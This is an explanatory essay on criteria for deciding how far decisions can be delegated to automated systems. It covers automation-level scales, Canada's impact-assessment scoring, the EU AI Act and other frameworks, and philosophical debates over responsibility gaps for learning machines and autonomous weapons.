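# Criteria for deciding how far a decision can be delegated to automated systems

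## What does it mean to delegate a decision, and in what degrees?

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a situation that software makes, or effectively settles, without a human weighing the case. Such decisions are now common. Public authorities use software to check who qualifies for social benefits, banks to approve credit, and employers to sort job applicants. Software is attractive because it is fast, does not tire, and can treat two identical files identically, which few offices staffed by people manage. The worry is that some decisions need more than speed and consistency.

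Governments, companies and ethicists have looked for criteria to separate the decisions a machine may make alone from those it may only advise on and those it should stay out of. Five criteria recur: whether someone is clearly accountable for the decision, whether anyone can undo its harm, how it affects the dignity of the person concerned, whether it requires choosing between values, and whether it must allow for exceptions. Applying them requires knowing exactly what the software is taking over.

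### Rules, single decisions and recommendations

For example, a town council that issues parking permits might adopt a rule allowing one permit per household, for people listed in the population register at an address in the zone. Somebody then has to apply that rule to each application. Software can do this while the councillors still decide what the rule is. A resident who thinks one permit per household is unfair is objecting to the councillors' decision, and replacing the program with a clerk would not change it.

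In practice, the line between setting a rule and applying it is less clear. A programmer has to settle points that the councillors left open, such as whether a student still registered at her parents' address counts as a resident. A clerk would have settled these case by case, using discretion, the freedom to choose among several permissible outcomes, whereas the programmer settles them once for everybody. With machine learning, where software derives a pattern from past cases, nobody may have written down the working rule. An office that delegates individual decisions to such software then also delegates part of the rule.

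The other distinction is between a decision and a recommendation. Software that recommends is supposed to leave the outcome to a person, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, doubts that this holds up in practice. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of a tool that the Durham police in England introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool's rating. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for cases where a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, which makes the process in effect automated. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the system is deciding. That seems right as a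 working presumption, though a clerk who reads the file and often agrees with good advice is still deciding.

### Ten levels and four functions

There are many intermediate arrangements between a human making a decision alone and a machine making it alone. The best-known list of them comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles. An operator steering a mechanical arm on the seabed works through murky water and a poor connection, so it makes sense to let a computer on the vehicle handle some of the work. The study describes how much the computer does on a scale of ten levels, given here in the shortened form that later writers use, with a refused parking permit as the example.

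| Level | What the computer does | The parking permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The clerk checks the register and decides |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every outcome open to the clerk |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows "refuse" and "request documents" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "refuse" |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | The refusal goes out when the clerk clicks |
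| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The refusal goes out at five o'clock unless the clerk stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The refusal goes out at once and the clerk gets a copy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | The clerk can look the refusal up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the computer so decides | The clerk hears only of refusals that the program selects |
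| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | No one at the council hears of the refusal |

The steps between levels are not equally large, and the important one is from level 5 to level 6. If the clerk is ill, busy or inattentive, the refusal is held up at level 5 but goes through at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the computer always acts first, and the levels differ only in what people find out afterwards. This difference still matters a good deal, because people cannot correct mistakes they do not know about.

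Sheridan and Verplank used the levels to describe a space of design options. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken them more seriously than expected. One weakness of a single scale is that it gives the whole decision one level. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a decision into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. In the permit office, software might fetch the register entry and compare it with the application by itself, leave the choice to the clerk, and then print and post the letter by itself.

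The degree of delegation, meaning how much of a decision someone hands over, is therefore better described separately for each of the four functions than by a single number. Separating them also makes it easier to see how a recommendation can settle a case. If the analysis stage labels a person "not a resident", the clerk who formally makes the choice has little left to decide.

Parasuraman and his co-authors proposed criteria meant to give an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The primary criteria concern the human operator: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency (the operator stops checking) and loss of skill. The secondary criteria are the automation's reliability, the risks from the consequences of its decisions and actions, and the ease of fitting it into the wider system. Parasuraman and his colleagues explain that reliability comes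 second because automation changes what people do and does not simply replace them, so a reliable machine can still leave an operator who no longer follows what is going on.

Reliability and the cost of error can be combined into an expected loss, the probability of a mistake multiplied by its cost. Suppose a permit program wrongly refuses one applicant in a thousand and each mistake costs 50 euros to put right. The expected loss is five cents per application, and few clerks could match it. This calculation is sensible and may be enough for many decisions. But it requires a cost everyone can agree on, and the engineers' list has no separate criterion for the person affected, who, unlike an object on the seabed, may have a view on how the decision is made.

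### In, on and out of the loop

Most public debate uses three coarser terms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision. With a human on the loop, a person watches an otherwise automated process and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, no person takes part in individual decisions. The terms are common in military writing. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on the US Department of Defense's use of AI, quotes a definition of human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force only on a human command.

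Roughly, levels 1 to 5 of the older scale put the human in the loop, and level 6 puts the human on it. Level 7 also puts the human on the loop if the clerk who receives the copy can still stop the letter or repair the damage. Otherwise the human is out of the loop, as at the higher levels. Even then, people have written the rule and chosen the software, and may audit the results later. These terms describe where a person stands in the process, but the legal tests of human involvement depend on whether that person has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result.

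The same ideas now appear in work on AI agents, which are programs built on language models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate the levels with the same agent, tools and request throughout, asking for an account of how generative AI has affected the American economy. With the user as operator, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms and summarises documents on request. With the user as consultant, the agent plans and does the work, then asks for feedback. The agent contacts an approver only when a specified risk requires approval, and an observer can only monitor. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents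 that organisations build for themselves, adopts these five levels and traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank.

The illustration is a thought experiment, but it supports the most important claim here, which is that autonomy is a choice developers make and is separate from capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a modest one run unattended if its task is narrow enough. So a high test score does not settle how much to delegate. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent is able to do. An agent that has only a calculator may run all day without supervision and do little harm. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. A permit program that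 can also order a tow truck could do more harm than one that can only print permits, even if both are at level 10.

Ivanov (2023), in *Automated decision-making*, argues that leaving humans out of the loop works best for quick, standardised and frequent decisions in a well-defined context, where a wrong decision does little damage. Complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and significant ethical issues need a human in or on the loop, and decisions that require high transparency should stay with humans. The argument is conceptual, and Ivanov does not test it on cases. The claim about transparency is doubtful as a general claim, because a program that applies fixed rules can leave a more complete record of how it reached a decision than a clerk does. "Significant ethical issues" also covers several things that need separate treatment.

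### Five criteria beyond accuracy

Accountability is the duty of a person or body, identified by name or office, to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it turns out to be wrong.

Reversibility depends on whether somebody can undo a decision's effects, and not only the decision itself, in time and at a bearable cost. A council can cancel a wrongful refusal in a minute, but by then the applicant may have lost a job because they had no car.

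Dignity is a person's standing as someone to whom others owe reasons and consideration, rather than as an object to be processed. One has to ask whether leaving this decision to a machine denies the person that standing, even if the outcome is correct.

In a value conflict, every option sacrifices something that matters and there is no agreed way to rank the losses, as when night nurses and families with small children both need the forty remaining spaces. We need to find out whether the decision itself requires such a choice, or whether someone with the authority to choose has already done so in the rule.

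An exception is a case where applying the general rule correctly would defeat the rule's purpose or treat the person concerned unjustly. Will such cases occur, and will anyone notice them?

These concerns arise in different settings. Accountability and dignity are prominent in the debate on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns for a ban on them, argued that the obstacles to holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter future violations. Reversibility is among the main risk factors in IMDA's guidance on office software. For exceptions, the EDPS gives the example of a welfare system processing an applicant whose income records contradict her declaration, or whose hardship is undocumented. It recommends that the system alert a human and, where necessary, hand the case over, which is called deferral.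 Feng and colleagues discuss a milder form of value conflict, in which a step depends on the user's preferences. They treat how an agent can reliably detect such steps as an open question.

All five apply in addition to accuracy, the share of decisions that match the right answer. Accuracy is rightly the usual first test, because accountability can't make up for a system that is wrong half the time. But a program that errs on one application in a thousand can still leave that applicant with nobody to complain to, or with a loss that no correction can repair. Where values conflict, there may be no agreed right answer to measure accuracy against. Exceptions are the most awkward of the five. If the test counts a decision as right whenever it follows the rule, then refusing a permit to a live-in carer registered at another address counts as a success.

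The criteria apply to the human procedure that a machine would replace as much as to the machine. A clerk with eighty files to clear in a morning may give no reasons, overlook the carer and be impossible to trace a year later. Delay is also a harm, sometimes an irreversible one. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale.

### Gates, scores and safeguards

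People who agree on all five criteria can still disagree about how to apply them, because a criterion can be used in three ways.

A criterion can be a gate, which forbids or permits delegation regardless of the other criteria. Human Rights Watch (2020) takes this position on autonomous weapons, writing that for many people delegating life-and-death decisions would cross a "moral red line" and that using such weapons would undermine the rights to life, remedy and dignity. These objections would remain even if the weapons aimed more accurately. A gate can also limit the degree of delegation, for instance by requiring a human in the loop while letting machines gather information.

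A criterion can instead add to a score, a number that combines several criteria so that a good result on one can offset a bad result on another. Formal grading schemes make this weighing explicit, while some assessments weigh criteria without assigning numbers. For example, an organisation using Singapore's framework has to find some way to weigh together factors that include, as listed by the legal publisher Conventus Law, the sensitivity of the domain, access to sensitive data, the scope and reversibility of actions, the level of autonomy and the complexity of the task.

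Scores are useful because a low rating on one criterion can offset a high rating on another, but this also makes them dangerous. For example, an electricity company that wants software to disconnect households with unpaid bills might rate each criterion from 0 (no concern) to 4 (grave concern) and automate any decision with a total of 8 or less. Accountability gets 0, since a named manager answers for every disconnection. Dignity and value conflict get 1 each, and exceptions get 2. Reversibility gets 4, because some customers depend on a ventilator at home. The total is 8, so the software may proceed, with clear accountability offsetting a risk of death. If the company had treated reversibility as a gate that could rule out automation on its own, it would have kept the software from disconnecting anyone, including the many households that would have come to no harm.

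In the third arrangement, a criterion triggers a particular safeguard, so the decision is delegated with a condition attached at the point where the concern arises. IMDA recommends that organisations using agents define checkpoints that require human approval, for example before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. The electricity company could likewise let software track bills, send reminders and propose payment plans, but require an employee to telephone the household before anyone cuts the supply. This is often the most attractive of the three arrangements because it keeps most of the speed. However, it depends on someone identifying the dangerous steps beforehand, and on the employee who makes the call being free to leave the power on.

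## How do existing rules grade decisions?

Canada's federal government uses a points system to grade automated decisions on criteria like these, and it publishes the scoring rules, so anyone can check the arithmetic. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019. It requires a department to complete and publish a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before using software to make or support a decision about a person. The points from the answers add up to a score, which places the system at an impact level from I to IV. The level determines the safeguards, including whether a human has to make the final decision.

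The directive also covers software that only makes recommendations to an officer who makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore cannot avoid the assessment by having somebody click "approve" on every output. However, the directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, according to *Directive* (Mabkhout, 2026), a legal dictionary entry that puts the number of institutions covered at about 97. Systems older than April 2020 are also exempt unless a department has changed them significantly. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for fitting an American risk framework to Canadian rules, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems, presumably meaning those that the directive already covered and that had to comply with its latest amendments.

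### From 65 questions to a level

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as it stood in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

| Risk area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups served, legal authority | 10 | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who in the department is accountable | 9 | 17 | 10.1% |
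| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | The kind of decision and its line of business | 1 | 8 | 4.7% |
| Impact | Rights, dignity, health, income, environment, reversibility, duration | 20 | 52 | 30.8% |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, accuracy, bias | 16 | 55 | 32.5% |

The points from these six areas add up to the raw impact score. Another 41 questions cover what the department is doing about the risks, and good answers can reduce the score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. Up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

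Data can add more points to the total than all the effects on people combined. One argument for this is that software can misread or leak a million files at once. But a medical record is also sensitive when a clerk handles it, so its sensitivity is little help in deciding whether the clerk or the program should make the decision. The total measures the risk of the whole project, which only partly indicates how far a department should delegate the decision.

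Officials who do not know the answer to a question are told to choose the option with the lowest score. This is hard to defend, because a department that has never checked whether its mistakes can be undone scores as well as one that has found that they can. Departments must repeat the assessment before the system goes live, by which time they should know more. Still, if unknown answers received the highest score, departments would have a reason to find out.

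### What each level requires

The directive describes the typical effects of decisions at each level and sets duties for that level. The table's entries for effects and the human's role come from the 2023 text, and its last column comes from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the next revision.

| Level | Typical effects | Who may decide | Approval, 2023 text | Approval, 2024 draft |
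|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | Software alone | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | Software alone | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision | Deputy head | Deputy head |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision | Treasury Board | Treasury Board |

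An assistant deputy minister is the senior official in charge of a programme, a deputy head runs the whole department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. The approval rules therefore apply the accountability criterion as a safeguard by requiring someone more senior to approve the system when the decision is more serious.

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its summary of the changes, in *Progress on AI in government*, mentions stronger accountability for senior officials, which is consistent with the approvals in the draft. According to Mabkhout, the amended text requires a human to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV. The important boundary is therefore still between Levels II and III, at about half of the available points.

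Humans still oversee software below that boundary, at least under the draft. At Levels I and II, they take part in quality assurance and can override the system, and departments have to record overrides and complaints and use them to correct faults. At Levels III and IV, humans have to review the outputs for accuracy and appropriateness. In the previous section's terms, Levels I and II allow a human on the loop or out of it, while Levels III and IV require one in the loop.

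Other duties increase at different levels. Level I systems need no outside review, Levels II and III need review by one expert, and Level IV needs review by two. From Level II upwards, a person who loses a benefit or service is entitled to an explanation of how the system contributed to the decision and which factors mattered most. At Level I, the department only has to publish a general account. The individual explanations are the closest the scheme comes to treating dignity as something owed to each person rather than as another impact to score.

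### A grave decision at Level II

An irreversible decision can score below Level IV, even though the level descriptions suggest it would end up there. Suppose a department writes a simple program to decide which stranded citizens get the last seats on an evacuation flight. The program gets full marks for impact (52) and for the decision (8), since the people left behind may die, and no points for anything else. Its raw score is 60 out of 169, or 35.5%, which puts it at Level II, where the 2023 text required no direct human involvement.

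The example is artificial because no real program would score zero on data, and few would get full marks on all twenty impact questions, which also cover harm to ecosystems. A system with these 60 points would need about 27 of the remaining 109 to reach Level III. A large, complicated project would probably score that many, but a small, simple one might not.

The same sums limit how much reversibility can affect a system's level. The whole impact area is worth 30.8% of the total, and the questions on reversibility and duration are only part of it, so they cannot lift a system above Level II by themselves. They can raise it to Level III only if other answers have already brought it close. Conversely, a system with no points for impact or for the kind of decision, but full marks everywhere else, would score 109, or 64.5%. That is Level III, so a human would have to make every final decision,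 even though a wrong one would have little effect on anyone.

This is the offsetting problem of the electricity company in the previous section, in a scheme that a government actually uses. The questionnaire is still useful, because a department with dozens of projects needs some way to work out which ones deserve a closer look, and a points total does that reasonably well. But the total also determines whether a human must make the decision, even though the gravity of the decision accounts for only about a third of the points. A department that notices the mismatch can put a human in charge anyway, but the level would not require it to.

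### When safeguards lower the level

The 41 mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consulting people and 67 for measures such as checking data, keeping audit trails and protecting privacy. If a department gets at least 80% of these points, the tool deducts 15% from its raw impact score. Otherwise, the score stays the same.

A system with a raw score of 90, or 53.3%, belongs at Level III, so a human must make the final decision. If the department then improves its safeguards until its mitigation answers reach 62 points, just over the 80% line, the score falls to 76.5, or 45.3%, and the system moves down to Level II. With 61 points, it would receive no deduction and stay at Level III.

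By the same calculation, the deduction moves systems with raw scores between about 86 and 99 from Level III to Level II, and those between about 128 and 149 from Level IV to Level III. Above that range it doesn't change the level, so a system with the full 169 points stays at Level IV even with every safeguard in place. Departments can also earn the deduction without consulting anyone, since the other safeguards are worth 67 points, or 87% of the maximum for safeguards.

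According to the same page, implementing the measures that the directive requires at a given level does not change the level. This is consistent with the previous rule because mitigation answers count while a department is filling in the questionnaire, and the required measures follow only after the tool has produced a level.

Without the second rule, a system could alternate between Levels II and III. A Level III system must have a human make the final decision. If appointing that human lowered the system to Level II, the requirement would no longer apply, and the department could remove the human. The system would then return to Level III.

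The separation is not complete, though. A department can change the level by completing a new assessment, and the directive requires departments to review their assessments regularly. Some required measures, such as explanations and ways to challenge a decision, resemble those covered by the mitigation questions. So a department could build safeguards for a Level III system, reassess it, earn the deduction and then let the software decide alone. That may be fine if the safeguards catch the errors that the human was there to catch, but an audit trail and a privacy review don't make an irreversible decision easier to reverse.

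### What departments have published

Published assessments are less dramatic than the constructed cases. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system used in employment insurance work give a raw score of 30 and Level I, with no direct human involvement required. Another employment insurance system helps staff work through a backlog by picking out claims where a recalculation would probably change the benefit. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give a lower score, 27, but a higher level, II.

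This is almost certainly because the two assessments used different versions of the questionnaire. Level II starts at 26%, so a score of 27 reaches it only if the maximum score is no more than slightly above 100. The government added questions in 2023 and more detailed ones in 2025. A raw score therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing which version it came from, and two departments can compare their scores only if they used the same version.

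Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), published an assessment with a raw score of 52 and a rating of Level II. The assessment got 35 points for mitigation but no deduction, so the safeguards did not affect the level. The department also said it may not disclose its rules to the public, to protect the integrity of the immigration system. This concern is serious because applicants who know the rules can tailor their files to them. But withholding the rules also makes the result harder to contest, and a points total gives outsiders little help in contesting it.

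Mabkhout counts only 32 published assessments, while a federal register lists more than 400 AI systems from 42 institutions. The comparison is rough, because the register includes systems that departments are only considering and others that fall outside the directive. She still concludes that the directive's effects remain fairly limited. Departments also grade their own systems. The Treasury Board can withhold money from departments that do not comply, but the directive gives no remedy to the people affected by a decision.

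### Criteria behind a list

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets most risk grades in advance, so organisations have less to work out themselves. Article 6 classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. High-risk systems may still automate decisions, but they are subject to duties on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight (Article 14). The separate right concerning solely automated decisions, in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, continues to apply.

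The criteria apply when the European Commission considers changing the list. It can add a use in one of the listed areas if the risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as that of the uses already there. The factors it must consider under Article 7(2) include how autonomously the system acts, whether a human can override it, how far people depend on the outcome, whether they are in a weak position towards the organisation using the system, and what redress existing law offers them. The Commission must also consider the likely benefits, so there is at least room to argue that automation would treat people better than the present procedure does.

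Article 7 also requires the Commission to consider how easily somebody could correct or reverse an outcome, but an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily correctable or reversible. Because these are the harms that lead the Commission to apply the article, reversibility can hardly ever count in a system's favour. If a program wrongly denies a student a university place, the university may be able to restore it the next morning, but the Commission could not treat the harm as slight on that ground if the refusal infringed the student's rights. This restriction seems intended to stop companies from arguing that every mistake can be put right on appeal. It also means that Article 7 barely distinguishes mistakes that can be fixed within a day from those with lifelong effects.

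Article 6(3) works in the other direction and releases some systems from the list. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. To qualify, it must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents;
- improve the result of work that a human has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
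- detect patterns or departures from them in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating the documents.

These exemptions roughly follow the division of a decision into functions. Systems that fetch or tidy information are usually not classed as high-risk, while those that choose an outcome usually are. For the analysis in between, a system is always high-risk if its use is on the Act's list and it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their performance or reliability. Software that copies employment dates from a CV into a table may therefore be exempt, but software that ranks the candidates is not. The provider makes the initial judgement about an exemption and has to document it. As in Canada, this means that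 the organisation doing the grading has an interest in a lower grade.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### Prohibitions, matrices and attribution

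The evacuation program would fare differently under the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), adopted by the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. The Recommendation calls for a human to make the final decision when the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, or when the decision may involve life and death. It adds that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Clean data and a simple algorithm would not remove the need for a human to make the final decision, though software could still gather the names and compare the cases.

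The Recommendation is not binding, and its wording would cause problems if it were. Many trivial acts, such as sending an email, are irreversible. Some life-and-death decisions also have to be made faster than a human can make them. If a car's automatic emergency brake waited for the driver's approval, people would die. The phrase "as a rule" allows an exception for the brake but provides no test for identifying other exceptions.

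Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), which preceded the IMDA's framework for agents, recommends that organisations place a decision in a matrix by the severity and probability of harm. The position helps them choose whether to have a human in the loop, out of it, or "over" it, which corresponds to what others call on the loop. An online shop that recommends products can leave humans out, because an unwanted suggestion does little harm.

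Like the expected loss in the previous section, the matrix uses the probability and severity of harm, but it doesn't multiply them. This is an advantage because a one-in-a-million chance of a death and a frequent loss of a few cents can have the same expected loss, yet they fall in different corners of the matrix, where somebody has to think about them separately. The framework also mentions reversibility, and with it the chance of redress, as well as whether it is feasible to involve a human at all, which it is not in high-speed trading. It leaves organisations to decide how to handle the mixed cases, including the rare catastrophe. The newer guidance on agents is more specific, since it attaches human approval to individual irreversible actions within a task.

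*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes finer distinctions between tasks, based on characteristics that include complexity, criticality, uncertainty, verifiability, reversibility and subjectivity. Irreversible tasks call for tighter limits on an agent's authority. Highly subjective tasks, where success depends on someone's preferences, call for a human to specify what they want and give feedback along the way. Verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result, is a useful addition because a reversible decision will stand if nobody can tell it was wrong. The framework is mainly about agents that delegate tasks to other agents and to people. None of these characteristics deals specifically with the people a decision affects, such as benefit claimants.

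The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022), a set of model rules, place duties on the operator, the organisation that chooses to automate, rather than grading decisions. The operator must follow whatever law would apply if a human made the decision, attribute the decision to itself even though a machine produced it, and disclose the automation unless this is obvious or unnecessary. In return, as a general rule, automation alone does not make a decision invalid.

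These principles make accountability a condition of delegating but set no limit on how much can be delegated. Under the rule about existing law, if a statute obliges a caseworker to consider hardship, the program that replaces the caseworker must take it into account too. A department whose software cannot do this has a legal problem, whatever its score. Some national laws go further and bar full automation wherever officials have discretion.

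The table compares these schemes on the five criteria. Almost all of them include accountability and reversibility, though a reversible outcome only avoids adding a few points to the score in Canada and counts for almost nothing under Article 7. The schemes mostly leave out value conflict. One likely reason is that they grade decisions by the amount of harm, which doesn't measure a conflict between values. For example, a program that allocates evacuation seats to the sick before families with children may be accurate, lawful and closely supervised. Even if the program were rated at the highest impact level, the department still wouldn't know from the rating whether anyone with the authority to set that order had done so.

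| Scheme | Accountability | Reversibility | Dignity | Value conflict | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive and assessment | Safeguard: a responsible official, with more senior approval at higher levels | Score: part of the impact area | Score: part of the impact area; explanations as a safeguard | Omitted as a separate criterion | Safeguard: human override and ways to challenge a decision |
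| EU AI Act, Articles 6 and 7 | Factor: whether existing law offers redress | Factor: harm to health, safety or rights never counts as easily reversible | Indirect: through fundamental rights and imbalance of power | Omitted | Factor: whether a human can override the system |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Condition: responsibility must rest with people or legal entities | Gate: a human makes the final determination | A founding value, with no separate test for delegation | No test for delegation | No test for delegation |
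| Singapore, 2020 matrix and 2026 agent guidance | Safeguard: organisations assign responsibility to people | Further factor in 2020; risk factor and approval checkpoint in 2026 | Omitted from the matrix | Omitted from the matrix | Safeguard: a supervisor can take over in unexpected situations |
| ELI, Principles 1 to 4 | Condition: the operator cannot disown the decision | No separate rule | Indirect: disclosure of automation | No separate rule | Indirect: the law for human decisions still applies |
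| Tomašev and colleagues | Part of what delegation transfers | Factor: tighter limits on irreversible tasks | Omitted from the task characteristics | Partial: subjective tasks need human guidance | Partial: uncertainty is a task characteristic |

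## Is it clear who answers for the decision?

Almost all of these schemes require a person or organisation to answer for an automated decision, on the assumption that someone can. Since 2004, several philosophers have argued that some machines can cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible, because nobody had enough control or knowledge. They call this a responsibility gap. How much it matters depends on what "responsible" means, since someone can be responsible in one sense but not in another.

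### Blame, liability and accountability

Suppose the permit program wrongly refuses a resident and the council tows her car. Someone is to blame if they acted wrongly and had the knowledge and control to do better, and liable if the law makes them pay or accept a penalty. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone and bear the consequences. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) adopts a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which the explanation is owed to a forum, such as a court or a council committee, that can ask questions and pass judgement.

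If the cause was a damaged entry in the population register that no reasonable check would have caught, nobody is to blame. The council may still be liable and refund the towing fee. If the refund comes with a form letter that doesn't explain the error, nobody has been accountable to the resident. The head of parking could instead trace the error, explain it to her and to a council committee, and accept the committee's instructions about future checks. He would then be accountable for a mistake that was not his fault and that he did not have to pay for.

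An insurance fund can therefore cover liability without settling who is to blame or who is accountable. Most of the philosophical argument is about blame, but the criterion for delegating decisions is about accountability, and someone can be accountable for a decision even when no one is to blame for it.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the example of a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual settles who answers. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the owner is responsible, and if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement:

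1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they sufficiently control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose otherwise.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. People who cannot predict a machine's behaviour do not sufficiently control it.
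4. Human supervision cannot always restore control, because some machines are too fast or have better information than the supervisor.
5. For some harms, it would therefore be unjust to hold either the manufacturer or the operator responsible.

Matthias thinks that giving up such machines is not a realistic option, so society has to find some way of dealing with the gap.

Step 3 requires too much. The manufacturer could have known that a lift that learns by trial and error will sometimes strand people, and could have set a maximum wait, even though it could not have known that this executive would miss this meeting. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it does not guarantee against errors. But people routinely answer for risks they can only estimate. A surgeon who fails to mention a one-in-a-hundred complication is not excused because she couldn't have known which patient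 would suffer it.

Matthias also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the conclusion look broader than it is. The law can make a manufacturer pay compensation even when it is not at fault, so the argument shows at most that no one can be blamed for what the machine does. It also applies only to machines that keep learning in use, because a program that applies a fixed rule, such as one for parking permits, is fairly predictable.

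### Sparrow's three candidates

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) argues on related grounds that deploying fully autonomous weapons would be unethical. Sparrow imagines an aircraft directed by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, though it has not malfunctioned and its orders were clear. He argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. Otherwise, courts could not prosecute war crimes, and the dead would not get the minimum respect owed even to an enemy. He then considers who could be held responsible.

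The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and the more the weapon learns from experience, the less its choices reflect the code they wrote. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer accepts a risk by using the weapon, as with artillery shells that may land off target. Sparrow thinks this is enough to hold the officer responsible when a weapon is merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders no longer determine what it does, and punishing the officer would be unfair.

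Holding the machine responsible makes sense only if punishing it makes sense. Sparrow argues that punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way people would take morally seriously, and he does not expect machines to have that capacity in the foreseeable future. Destroying the aircraft might satisfy a wish for revenge, but it would not be punishment.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are not mature enough to answer for what they do. The comparison is a good one, but it weakens his conclusion about the officer. International law treats recruiting young children to fight as a war crime, and few people would excuse a warlord because he could not control what the children did. Someone who chooses to send out something they cannot control can answer for that choice. Sparrow could reply that the officer is then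 guilty of a reckless deployment and not of each killing. That seems right, and it leaves a smaller but real gap in responsibility when the officer had good grounds to trust the weapon and it committed an atrocity anyway.

### Can someone accept responsibility in advance?

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a person of high rank, such as a general or a president, agree beforehand to take the blame for whatever military robots do, as a condition of holding the office. They call this a "blank check". A ship's captain already accepts blame for officers under her command, even when no clear causal chain leads back to her. Consent is supposed to distinguish this arrangement from scapegoating. Under this proposal, the military should not deploy the robots if nobody is willing to accept the blame.

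The proposal has a practical advantage, because someone who expects to be punished has a strong reason to test the robots first. But consent transfers less responsibility than Champagne and Tonkens claim. If a man agrees to go to prison for whatever his neighbour does, and the neighbour commits murder, the man has not become a murderer. Consent can transfer a duty to pay or explain, and it can make someone blameworthy for signing carelessly, but not for the act itself. Signing is also of little use unless the signatory can inspect the system and refuse to deploy it.

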